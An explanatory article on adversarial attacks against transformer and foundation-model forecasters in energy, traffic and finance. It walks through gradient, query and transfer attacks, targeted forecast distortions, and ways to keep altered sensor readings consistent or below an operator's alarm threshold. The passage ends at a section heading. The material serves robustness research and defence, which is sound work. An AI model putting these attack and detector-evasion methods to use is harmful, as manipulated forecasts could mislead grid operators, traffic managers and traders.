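# Adversarial attacks on transformer forecasters in energy, traffic and finance

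## What transformer forecasters do and who acts on their output

A time-series forecaster is a model that predicts the next values of a quantity from its recent ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the past two weeks of demand, or the speed on a road from speeds over the past few hours. It reads a fixed number of past values, called the input window, and predicts the values that follow over a period called the horizon. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) trains a forecaster to read 84 hours of a single customer's electricity use and predict the next 12. Grid operators, traffic managers and traders act on such forecasts, and sometimes software acts on them with no person in between.

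Researchers and businesses have used statistical methods for forecasting for decades. One example is ARIMA, which predicts a series from weighted sums of its past values and past forecast errors. Since about 2019, researchers have also built forecasting models from the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models.

Anyone who can change a forecaster's input can change its forecast. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the output as wrong as possible or to move it to a value the attacker wants. The idea comes from image recognition. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network that had labelled it a panda now labelled it a gibbon, with 99% confidence. The pattern worked because they had computed it from the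 network itself. A forecaster's input is a window of past values instead of a picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write the altered window as $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ holds one small change for each past value. The perturbation budget limits how far each value may move and how many values may move.

### From a window of readings to a forecast

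PatchTST is a useful example because later models reuse most of its parts. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard version that takes 336 values as input, which is two weeks of hourly data.

1. **Scaling.** The model subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a village and a city give inputs of similar size. It puts both numbers back at the end.
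2. **Patches.** It cuts the window into pieces of 16 values, starting a new piece every 8 values. With a little padding at the end this gives $\lfloor (336-16)/8 \rfloor + 2 = 42$ patches. Each patch is a token, the unit a transformer works on, much as a language model works on pieces of words. A single hourly reading means little alone, and the cost of the next step but one grows with the square of the number of tokens. On a benchmark of road traffic, patching cut the training time by a factor of 22.
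3. **Embedding.** A learned matrix turns each patch into a longer vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's place in the window.
4. **Attention.** From each patch the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values: $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In this way the patch for this Monday morning can draw on the patch for last Monday morning. Several such comparisons run side by side, and the layers stack.
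5. **Output head.** The model lays the resulting 42 vectors end to end, and one linear layer maps them to every value of the horizon at once, 96 hours for example. Then it undoes the scaling.

Training adjusts the matrices until the forecasts come close to the known outcomes. The matrices then stay fixed, and only the window changes from one forecast to the next. Each reading in the window affects the forecast both through the patches that contain it and through the mean and standard deviation that the model puts back at the end.

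### Three kinds of model

PatchTST is trained on one dataset, so its user needs a long history of those series and has to retrain it for a new set. It handles each series separately, with the same weights for all. iTransformer, which is also trained on one dataset, turns each whole series into one token and applies attention across the series, so one substation's readings can inform the forecast for another.

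Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on many kinds of series, and users then apply it to new ones without further training. The best-known families are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT. They are small compared with language models. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) lists 11.4 million parameters for Moirai 2.0 and 200 million for TimesFM 2.5. The current TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that TimesFM-3 splits the input window into patches of 32 values, forecasts the whole horizon in one pass, and was trained on more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series.

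*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) adds a second direction of attention. Its layers alternate between attention along time within one series and attention across a group of related series at the same moment. The group can include covariates, which are outside quantities that help the prediction, such as a weather forecast or a holiday calendar. The model reads up to 8,192 past steps and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. For each future step it returns a set of quantiles, so a user can see a range as well as a central value. It runs on an ordinary processor. Each covariate is one more input that an attacker could alter. The weights are also public, so an attacker can download an exact copy of the model, which is most of what a white-box attack (one made with full knowledge of the model) requires.

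The third approach is to use a language model as the forecaster. LLMTime writes past values as strings of digits and has a general model such as GPT-4 or LLaMA continue the string. Time-LLM translates the series into representations that a language model can process and puts a text prompt in front. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) test both in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* and also classify TimeGPT as a language model. That label is a bit misleading because TimeGPT's developers trained it from scratch on time series, so it fits better with the foundation models.

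### How researchers measure a forecast's error

Nearly all the results in this field, attacked or not, come as one of two averages. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared gap. For outcomes $y$, forecasts $\hat{y}$ and a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_h - \hat{y}_h| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (y_h - \hat{y}_h)^2$$

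Suppose demand over three hours turns out to be 500, 520 and 540 megawatts, and the forecast was 502, 518 and 548. The forecast missed by 2, 2 and 8 megawatts. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 12/3 = 4 megawatts, and the mean squared error (MSE) is (4 + 4 + 64)/3 = 24. A forecast that missed by 4 megawatts every hour would have the same MAE but an MSE of only 16. MSE penalises large misses more heavily, so an attack that ruins a single hour shows up more strongly in MSE than in MAE.

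Both measures give the same score to a forecast 8 megawatts too high and one 8 megawatts too low, though the two errors can cost an operator very different amounts. Benchmark papers also tend to compute both measures on standardised data, so a reported MSE of 0.4 is in squared standard deviations, not in megawatts or kilometres per hour.

### Who runs these models

Public evidence that transformer forecasters are in use is strongest for electricity, but it is thin even there. AI forecasts are easy to find in control rooms, but it is hard to confirm that a particular one comes from a transformer.

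LF Energy (2024), an open-source energy foundation, summarises a talk by Stéphane Dellacherie of Hydro-Québec, Québec's power company, about a load-forecasting library in development since 2019. The library contains both transformers and convolutional networks, an older design. Dellacherie showed real-time results, including forecasts made during a polar vortex at −40°C, and credited the deep learning models with cutting human intervention in forecasting by 95%. The summary doesn't specify which design produces the forecasts that operators see. Either way, the reduction matters because fewer people now look at a forecast before someone uses it.

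Britain's National Energy System Operator uses an AI forecast of solar output in its control room. In its announcement, *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, Open Climate Fix reports that the forecast is 2.8 times as accurate as the operator's earlier tools. It describes the system as machine learning combined with satellite images and weather data, which isn't enough to class it as a transformer.

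The strongest statement about the use of foundation models comes from a vendor. In *Charging up*, a Google Cloud post about its customers, Smith writes that the American utility NextEra "is deploying" TimesFM 2.5. Smith connects the model with power-flow modelling and planning for load growth, but doesn't claim that it sets the daily load forecast. NextEra also uses an AI tool to schedule power plants and outages, and in September 2026 it credited the tool with more than $20 million in savings that year. Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, which reports the savings, describes no transformer forecaster inside the tool. It also reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is building a weather model with Google to improve its load planning.

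Other operators are more cautious. The trade publication Verdict describes the sector as experimenting and operators as hesitant to leave models they trust. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and cites an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had read. That would be a serious gap after an attack, because the altered readings are the main evidence of one.

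Researchers are testing foundation models on real grid data. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Chronos-2, without training on the series, is competitive with a transformer trained on years of a transmission operator's data. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) covers load, solar and wind in the Texas grid. Both are studies rather than deployments, but an operator would want to see studies like these before deploying a model.

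The usual evidence that transformers work for road traffic is their scores on a public archive of 862 hourly series, the common test for PatchTST and its rivals. Good scores show that a transformer can forecast road data, but not whether any road authority or navigation company runs one live.

In finance, *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) tests TimesFM 2.5 on returns, and *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests Chronos-2 on stocks and interest rates together. Both are academic experiments. Trading firms have good reason not to publish the models they use, because a profitable model loses its value once rivals copy it. Public research is therefore a poor guide to how widely the industry uses these models.

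Ebrahim and El-Kotory point out that the TimesFM-3 weights are licensed for non-commercial use only, so for now a utility or a fund can't simply download the newest version and trade on it.

### Whether a transformer is needed at all

An operator can avoid some of the risk by using a much simpler model, if it forecasts as well as a transformer. Researchers have debated whether one does since *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2022) replaced the transformer with a single matrix. The forecast is $\hat{y} = Wx$, so each future value is a weighted sum of the past values in the window. A variant called NLinear first subtracts the last value in the window, then adds it back to the forecast. Another, DLinear, separates a smoothed trend from the rest of the series and fits a matrix to each.

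On nine benchmarks, including traffic, electricity, weather and exchange rates, these models mostly beat the best transformer of the time by 20 to 50% in MSE. On exchange rates, simply repeating the last known value beat every transformer by around 45%. Zeng and colleagues offer two reasons. First, attention treats its inputs as a set, so the model knows their order only from position information added beforehand, yet nearly all the information in a time series is in the order. Second, earlier papers compared transformers that predict the whole horizon at once with rivals that predict one step at a time and accumulate errors, so the advantage attributed to transformers really came from a better way of producing the output.

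Nie and colleagues developed PatchTST in direct reply to the DLinear comparison. That comparison had used a window of 96 values for the older transformers and 336 for DLinear, so they reran three of the transformers at six window lengths and kept the best result for each. PatchTST's MSE was about 20% lower than those results. Its margin over DLinear was smaller, at about 10% on the traffic archive (0.367 against 0.410) with equal windows and a horizon of 96 hours.

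Whether transformers forecast better than linear models remained unsettled. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) notes that a later linear model, FITS, matched PatchTST on the standard benchmarks with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), a test of long-range temperature forecasting, NLinear had a test MSE of 0.52, compared with 1.44 for a plain transformer, but the transformers it discusses belong to the generation before PatchTST.

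The strongest evidence for transformers now comes from foundation models. Across 100 forecasting tasks, 68 of them with several interacting series, Ansari and colleagues find that Chronos-2 beats statistical methods, tree-based methods and networks trained for each task. Its average improvement over a simple seasonal rule is 11.8 percentage points larger than that of the best task-specific model. The comparison includes PatchTST but none of the one-layer linear models that outperformed some earlier transformers.

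A pretrained model may also have seen the test data in such benchmarks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from every model's training data. They therefore test models on 7,200 new series generated from nine known processes, forecasting 12 steps ahead. For every process and series length, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 has at most 1.31 times the error of the best method. Every classical method has at least 2.2 times the best method's error in some case, usually one with only two seasonal cycles to learn from. But automatic ARIMA is 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal ARIMA data with four or more cycles, and TimesFM-3's worst-case advantage largely disappears at horizons of 25 to 48 steps.

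How much Chronos-2 helps depends on the series. A system operator forecasting one regular load curve from years of history may lose little accuracy by using a linear model or ARIMA instead, and should at least measure how much. Someone with thousands of short series, or with demand that depends heavily on the weather, has more reason to use Chronos-2.

A linear model can also be attacked, but its worst case is easy to calculate. If an attacker can shift each past value by at most $\epsilon$, the forecast for step $h$ can move by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_{h,i}|$, where $w_{h,i}$ is the weight on past value $i$ for that step. An operator can compute this bound before deploying the model. A transformer has no such simple formula, so finding how far its forecast can move requires a search over possible changes to the input.

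## How an attack on a forecaster is built, and how it differs from one on an image classifier

An attack on a transformer forecaster is a search for the change to the input that serves the attacker best. Zhang and colleagues write it as a single optimisation problem, which covers nearly all the attacks in this field:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \sigma \cdot L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

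Here $x$ is the input window, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $f$ is the forecaster. $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows, $L$ is an error measure such as MSE, and $y$ is a reference curve. The attacker looks for the change that moves the forecast as far as possible from $y$ when $\sigma = +1$ (an untargeted attack), or as close as possible to $y$ when $\sigma = -1$ (a targeted attack). In a targeted attack, $y$ is the curve the attacker wants the forecast to follow.

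To build an attack, the attacker chooses a search method, what to use for $y$, and what to allow in $S$. The search methods come from image recognition almost unchanged, but the choices of $y$ and $S$ carry over much less well because time series differ from images in several ways that matter to an attacker.

### A linear example

This example uses a forecaster simple enough to attack by hand. It predicts the next hour's demand as a weighted sum of the previous 96 hourly values. Of the weights, 72 are +1/48 and 24 are −1/48. They add up to (72 − 24)/48 = 1, so if demand has been flat at 500 MW, the forecast is 500 MW. The attacker may change each reading by up to 20 MW, which is 4% of that level.

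To push the forecast up, the attacker adds 20 MW to every reading with a positive weight and subtracts 20 MW from every reading with a negative one. Each change raises the forecast by 20/48 MW, so 96 changes raise it by 40 MW, from 500 MW to 540 MW, an error of 8%.

Suppose instead that the readings are wrong by chance. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and +20 MW, so its standard deviation is $20/\sqrt{3} \approx 11.5$ MW. The standard deviation of the forecast is then $11.5 \times \sqrt{96}/48 \approx 2.4$ MW, because most of the errors cancel.

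| Change to the readings | How far the forecast moves |
|---|---|
| 20 MW on every reading, with the sign matched to its weight | 40 MW |
| 20 MW added to every reading | 20 MW |
| 20 MW with matched signs, but on only 12 readings | 5 MW |
| Random errors of up to 20 MW | 2.4 MW (one standard deviation) |

The worst case lies 17 standard deviations out, so no practical amount of testing with random noise would find it. With weights of equal size, the worst case for $n$ readings is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations out, so the distance grows with the window and would be about 32 for the 336 values in the standard PatchTST window. If a vendor adds random noise to the inputs and the forecasts barely move, that is decent evidence that the model can handle independent sensor faults, but almost no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

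Adding 20 MW to every reading shifts the forecast by half as much as the worst-case attack and requires no knowledge of the model's weights, but the attacker must alter all 96 readings. An attacker who can alter only 12 can shift the forecast by at most 5 MW, so a budget should limit the number of altered values as well as the size of each change.

### Searching with full knowledge of the model

In the linear example, the weights show which way to push each reading. A transformer has no fixed weight for each reading, so an attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each value in the window rises. Developers already compute gradients to adjust the model during training. An attacker keeps the model fixed and uses the gradient to change the data.

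The simplest attack uses the gradient once. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his colleagues used on the panda. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, write it for a forecaster as

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x), y)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any value. Every value moves by the full budget in the damaging direction. For the linear forecaster this is exactly the worst case. For a transformer it is a guess, because the gradient describes the model at the unaltered window. Once the readings have moved by 20 MW, the attention weights and the scaling have moved too, and some of the signs may now be wrong.

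Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(\delta^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\, \sigma L(f(x+\delta^{k}), y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_S$ cuts the change back to the budget if a step exceeds it. The search starts from a random point inside the budget, which makes it less likely to get stuck near a poor solution.

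Any weakness PGD finds is real, but finding none proves little. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026), which studies a neural network that helps operators at CERN align a crystal in the Large Hadron Collider, calls gradient attacks such as PGD "sound but incomplete". Proving that no harmful change exists is an NP-complete problem, so the computation can become infeasible as networks grow.

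A model can also resist PGD without being robust if it blocks the gradient that PGD relies on. Two of the six foundation models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the original Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete bins, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. The researchers think TimeMoE may disrupt the gradient in a similar way, because it routes each input through only some of its parts. Attackers can still use other methods against such models, so a good score against PGD alone doesn't show that a model is robust.

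Attacking a forecaster that draws random samples takes one more step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked recurrent networks, an older design than transformers. These networks generate many possible futures at random and average them, and the attacker needs the gradient of that average. The researchers computed it by fixing the random draws in advance and treating them as constants, which makes each sampled future an ordinary function of the input. Random output therefore does not by itself protect a forecaster.

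### Searching without the model

Outsiders rarely have the weights of a utility's own model. If they can send it inputs and see its forecasts, they can estimate the gradient by raising one value slightly, measuring how the objective changes, and repeating this for each of the other values. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) works this way. A full estimate takes at least one query for every value in the window, so long windows need many queries. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries on windows of 128 values, enough for fewer than four full estimates, and ZOO was the weakest of their methods.

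Their other query method, SimBA, does not use the gradient. It tries a small change in one direction, keeps it if the objective improves, tries the opposite change if it doesn't, and then repeats this with another direction. A direction can be a single reading or a whole pattern, such as a smooth wave, and patterns localised in both time and frequency worked best. Language models used as forecasters can also be attacked with queries alone. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a paper on defending energy forecasts, notes that the attack by Liu and colleagues on these models uses no gradients.

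A query to a forecaster reveals more than a query to many image classifiers, because the forecaster returns a number for every step of the horizon and each number moves a little with every change to the input. A classifier that returns only a label gives the same answer until the attack has nearly succeeded. An attacker could recover all the weights of the linear example with 97 queries, one for the unaltered window and one for a change to each of the 96 readings.

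A transfer attack needs no queries to the real model. The attacker trains a substitute on similar public data, uses it to compute the change, and applies that change to the real model's input. This works to the extent that the two models respond to the same readings in the same direction, but they need not match exactly. In the linear example, if the substitute has the wrong sign for 12 of the 96 weights, the forecast still moves by (84 − 12) × 20/48 = 30 MW, three quarters of the worst case. Qingzhao Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, treats the white-box result as an upper limit on what a transfer attack can do, which is a sensible way to read white-box results. When the real model is a public foundation model, the attacker can use it as the substitute and reach that limit.

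Anand and Pappas drop the substitute too. Their attack multiplies the whole window by a factor, assuming the forecast will grow roughly in proportion. The attacker needs no gradient, but must know the detector's alarm threshold and have a fair idea of the coming values. On electricity data, the resulting error was in the range of PGD with small and moderate step sizes. This shows that a crude attack can do real damage, but not that scaling is as good as a properly tuned search, because badly tuned PGD is easy to match.

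They tested a state-space model, not a transformer. For PatchTST, though, the proportionality is exact, because the model scales each window first and undoes the scaling last. If every reading is 4% too high, the scaled window is the same as it would be with the correct readings, so the steps in between produce the same output. Undoing the scaling then makes the forecast exactly 4% too high.

### The right answer does not exist yet

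An untargeted attack is supposed to maximise the model's error. An attacker who alters an image of a panda can measure that error, because the correct label is still "panda". When someone attacks a forecast of tomorrow's demand, nobody yet knows what demand will be, so the attacker has nothing to measure the error against.

Zhang and colleagues use the model's own forecast on the unaltered window as the reference $y$. The attack then maximises how far the forecast moves, which is close to, but not the same as, maximising its error when the model is good. If the clean forecast is 510 MW and demand turns out to be 530 MW, an attack that raises the forecast by 15 MW reduces the error from 20 MW to 5 MW.

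The substitution also makes the forecast and the reference identical at the start of the search, so the squared error and its gradient are both zero. A one-step attack would therefore leave the input unchanged. PGD avoids this only because it begins from a random change to the input.

Studies differ in whether they use the true future values to compute an attack. Su and colleagues do, so their results show what an attacker could have done with hindsight. Dang-Nhu and colleagues use both approaches. For electricity, they set the target 50% above or below the model's own expected value, which a real attacker could do. For stock trading, they build the target from the returns that followed, so that the best stocks look like the worst. A real attacker would have to know which stocks were about to rise, and could use that knowledge to make money more easily without the attack.

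A targeted attack can avoid this difficulty. Someone who wants tomorrow's forecast to come out 10% low needs only the current forecast. This makes targeted attacks more practical than their name suggests. In most settings they are also more useful to the attacker, because the direction of an error usually determines who gains from it.

### A curve instead of a label

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change $\delta$ to the input $x$ for which $f(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is the wrong label. A forecast has no label boundary to cross, so for forecasters they minimise the distance between the forecast and a target value while keeping the size of $\delta$ within a set limit. Almost any change to the input window moves the forecast by some amount, so success and failure are matters of degree.

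The attacker can also choose the shape of the target forecast. Zhang and colleagues build their targets from the clean forecast $\hat{x}$ as $y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the time step in the forecast horizon. Changing $a$ and $c$ gives four kinds of distortion. The last column below applies each to a forecast of 500, 520 and 540 MW.

| Target | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
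| Scaling | $a > 0$, $c = 0$ | With $a = 0.9$: 450, 468, 486 |
| Flipping | $a < 0$, $c = 0$ | With $a = -1$, measured from the mean of 520: 540, 520, 500 |
| Drifting | $a = 1$, $c = b\tau$ | With $b = 5$: 505, 530, 555 |
| Local offset | $a = 1$, $c$ nonzero at chosen steps | With 30 added to the second hour: 500, 550, 540 |

An attacker can flip a forecast, so that a morning rise becomes a fall, or make it drift, so that the error starts out harmless and grows. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to change the forecast's overall shape than to move a few chosen hours. This makes sense because one change to the input window affects every hour of the forecast, so an attacker who wants to move one hour has to keep most of the others from changing.

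However, an attack can leave some hours of a forecast nearly unchanged without being designed to. Dang-Nhu and colleagues tried to lower only the eighteenth hour of a 24-hour electricity forecast. In the examples they examined, the attacked forecast stayed close to the original for the first few hours and then fell well below it. An operator comparing the first hours with incoming demand would see nothing wrong until it was rather late to act.

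Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, bring in a second description of the curve. Any series is a sum of waves, from slow ones such as the daily cycle to fast ones that look like jitter, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Their attack minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{time}}$$

The time loss adds the size of the change to the squared gap between the forecast and the target. The frequency loss compares the waves that make up the altered window with those of the original, and the waves of the forecast with those of the target. The first comparison discourages jitter that would make the readings look strange, and the second helps the forecast match the target's rhythm.

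The tests of *Fre-CW* used PatchTST and the linear model DLinear, with a target 10% above the true future values. On electricity data, the average gap between PatchTST's forecast and the target was 0.247 without an attack, 0.185 under PGD and 0.154 under *Fre-CW*. An otherwise similar attack without the frequency loss reached 0.164, so about two thirds of the gain over PGD came from a better optimiser (an adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers) and one third from the frequency loss. DLinear was about as vulnerable as PatchTST, so the weakness isn't peculiar to transformers.

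### What "imperceptible" means for a series of readings

In image recognition, a change counts as small if a person can't see it. Nobody checks a forecaster's 96 input numbers by eye, and anyone who did couldn't tell whether a reading of 520 MW at 3 a.m. was correct or was 500 MW with 20 MW added.

The noise on the photograph left the right answer unchanged, so the network's new answer was plainly wrong. An altered window of demand, by contrast, is also a possible history of demand, so the right forecast can change with it. If every reading really had been 20 MW higher, a forecast 20 MW higher would be correct. Some of the movement that these attacks produce is therefore ordinary sensitivity, which a forecaster needs to work. The sensitivity is a defect when the forecast moves far more than the same change in real demand would justify, as when a pattern of small ups and downs moves it by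 40 MW.

People can't reliably judge by eye whether a time series has been altered, so data checks and physics have to set the standard for a change that would go unnoticed. For example, solar panels produce nothing at midnight, and the load on a substation should roughly equal the sum of the loads on its feeders. Feng and colleagues point out that changes are harder to hide in a time series than in an image, because a time series has far fewer values and often follows a regular cycle that a careless change would break.

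Fink and colleagues give the most careful account of what this means for a test, although their model is a classifier and not a forecaster. It reads two monitors that measure particle losses from the same beam. A disturbance in the beam shows up in both monitors, while electronic noise affects each one separately. They therefore build every change out of a shared part and an individual part:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \epsilon^{\text{com}}_{c}\,\delta^{\text{com}}_{t} + \epsilon^{\text{ind}}_{c}\,\delta^{\text{ind}}_{t,c}$$

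where $t$ is the time and $c$ the monitor. Their model takes the limit on the individual part from the standard deviation of the electronic noise. A budget set this way has a meaning that an arbitrary 10% lacks: the altered signal could pass for something the instruments really produce. The same construction would suit neighbouring substations, which share their weather, or two stocks in one industry.

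They also insist on changing the raw signal rather than the scaled one. Their network, like PatchTST, scales each window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a tester adds changes after that step, the result usually no longer has that mean and standard deviation, so no real signal could have produced it. Such a test measures how the model reacts to impossible inputs. (Standardising a whole dataset once, as the benchmarks do, is only a change of units and causes no such trouble.)

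### One reading in many windows

An attacker can alter each photograph in a set separately, but a forecaster's input windows overlap. If a forecaster takes the last 96 hourly readings as input and runs every hour, Tuesday's 3 a.m. reading appears in 96 successive windows, one place further back each time.

Su and colleagues noticed that most attacks on forecasters ignore the overlap between input windows. The usual method computes the best change for each window separately, so it may add 20 MW to the 3 a.m. reading for one forecast and subtract 20 MW from the same reading for the next. An attacker who tampers with the stored record can't do both, because the record holds only one value for that reading. Su and colleagues therefore require a single change $p_t$ for each moment $t$, shared by every window that contains it. To find it, they add up the gradients from all those windows and step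 in the direction that does the most damage overall.

In the linear example, this constraint halves the attacker's maximum effect on the average forecast. As the window slides along, each reading passes through all 96 positions, of which 72 have positive weights and 24 have negative ones. Raising a reading by 20 MW therefore adds 20/48 MW to 72 forecasts and subtracts the same amount from 24, for a total increase of 20 MW over 96 forecasts. So over a long run, an attacker can raise the forecasts by at most 20 MW on average. A single forecast can still move by 40 MW, but the ones before and after it will move less.

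People rarely act on one forecast in isolation. If the forecast for 6 p.m. jumps by 40 MW and returns to its earlier value an hour later, an operator will suspect a fault. Fink and colleagues regard an error that lasts for only one window as spurious. They looked for chains of errors that persist from window to window while the altered readings stay consistent, and they found some.

Whether the constraint applies depends on where the attacker can alter the data. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) defines two attackers. One changes each item of the stream once. The other intercepts the data on its way to the model and can change an item differently each time a window includes it, so it has the full 40 MW available for every forecast. Overlapping windows then contain different values for the same hour. An operator who logs the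 model's inputs can compare the overlaps and investigate any mismatch that isn't a routine data revision.

### Attacking data as they arrive

Even a consistent attack may rely on readings from the future. Su and colleagues choose the change to Tuesday's 3 a.m. reading using all the windows that contain it, and the last of those ends four days later. An attacker on a live stream would have to choose the change without those later readings.

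*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to study an attacker who sees only past values and can alter only future ones. One of its examples is a trading model that bases its decisions on a long price history, where a manipulator can influence coming prices but not past ones. Waiting lets the attacker see more of the window but leaves less of it to change.

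One attack on data that arrive in real time replaces the search with a prediction. The attacker first computes ordinary attacks on complete recordings, then uses them to train a second network to predict the next change from the part of a recording that has already arrived. This works because the earlier part of a recording helps predict what will come next, and so which change will help the attack. The method was tested on a system that recognises voice commands, where speed was a further obstacle because an existing attack took about an hour for a single speech sample. With hourly electricity data, an attacker would have time for a full search between readings.

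If altering every reading is too conspicuous, the attacker must also choose when to act. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) lets the attacker pick only $k$ moments out of $n$, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$ and each choice is final. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. The usual strategy is to reject the first candidates to learn the standard, then accept the next one who is better than all of them.

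*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies selective timing to attacks on forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker has full knowledge of the model, a convolutional network, but can store only a short stretch of recent data. At each step the forecaster predicts a range for the next value, and the attacker acts when that range is among the widest 10% or so of recent ranges. Many of the attacks coincided with peaks in demand.

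The paper describes these as moments when the model is confident, but a wide range normally means the model is unsure, and the paper notes elsewhere that ranges widen in volatile periods. So the rule attacks when the model is least sure. The main result is an error up to 2.42 times that of an attack which ignores uncertainty and strikes about equally often. This comparison counts only the moments under attack and doesn't subtract the error the model would have made at those moments anyway. Moments when the model is unsure are probably hard to forecast even with clean data, so the timing of the attack contributes less to the error than the figure suggests.

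A live attacker has one advantage because the readings they can still change are those closest in time to the forecast, which Zhang and colleagues found tend to influence it most.

### How to limit the attacker on paper

Any test has to decide what the attacker may do, and the result depends heavily on this choice. The usual answer is a cap on each value. Zhang and colleagues add a cap on how many values may change:

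$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

Under the first condition, the attacker can alter at most a fraction $r$ of the $L$ values in the window. The second limits the size of each change to $\epsilon$.

Papers cap the size of an attacker's changes in different ways, which makes their caps hard to compare. Su and colleagues allow a change of up to 10% of each reading, which sensibly prevents an attacker from altering a reading of zero, such as solar output at night. Feng and colleagues allow up to 0.25 on normalised data. Dang-Nhu and colleagues measure changes relative to the price, since the price of one share is an arbitrary unit, and limit their combined size over the whole window. A cap of 0.016 then permits a change of 1.6% to one price or 0.16% to each of a hundred. Zhang and colleagues multiply $\epsilon$ by the variance of the window. As written,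 their formula gives a cap in squared units, so unless the data are standardised first, the same $\epsilon$ is far looser for a series in kilowatts than for the same series in megawatts.

The bigger objection is that real attackers face no such cap. Qingzhao Zhang argues that the cap was carried over from attacks on images, where it was meant to keep changes too small to see. Someone who controls a sensor can choose what it reports. If the only check in the linear example is that demand must lie between 0 and 1,000 MW, each reading can move by 500 MW instead of the assumed 20 MW, and the forecast can move by 1,000 MW.

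Anand and Pappas use the operator's alarm as the limit on the attack. Their detector computes a score for the incoming data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The attacker may do anything that keeps the score below the threshold, so the search runs until the next step would set off the alarm. The operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable. A lower threshold restricts the attacker more but causes more false alarms, which wear out the staff. In their experiments, one detector raised 4 to 5 false alarms a month and another raised 2 to 3 a year.

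This limit can allow much stronger attacks than a cap. Anand and Pappas describe a case, possible in some state-space models, in which an attack drives the model's internal state to enormous values while the detector's score stays close to zero. No cap on total size would permit it. Detectors that compare each new reading with the forecaster's prediction for that hour also have a more ordinary weakness, because those predictions come from data that the attacker may already have altered. If the readings drift slowly enough, the predictions drift with them.

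The third approach requires the altered data to look like something that really happens. Qingzhao Zhang's attack on traffic forecasters doesn't limit the size of a change, but it penalises readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change too abruptly, so the result resembles a real traffic jam. Zhang also restricts the attacker to a few sensors and measures the damage only on the roads the attacker cares about, since an average over the whole network would hide it. Fink and colleagues apply the same idea on a smaller scale with their shared and individual parts.

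A test that caps the size of the changes to the input shows how sensitive the model is, and assessors can use it to compare models fairly if the caps match. A test that keeps the changes below the alarm level shows what would get past the checks the operator actually runs, so assessors have to repeat it whenever those checks change. Changes shaped like real events are the hardest to deal with, because a forecaster that learned to ignore them would also ignore the real events. Checking the data against each other won't show whether such an event is real, so the operator needs a measurement from a source the attacker doesn't control.

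## What tests of transformer forecasters under attack have found

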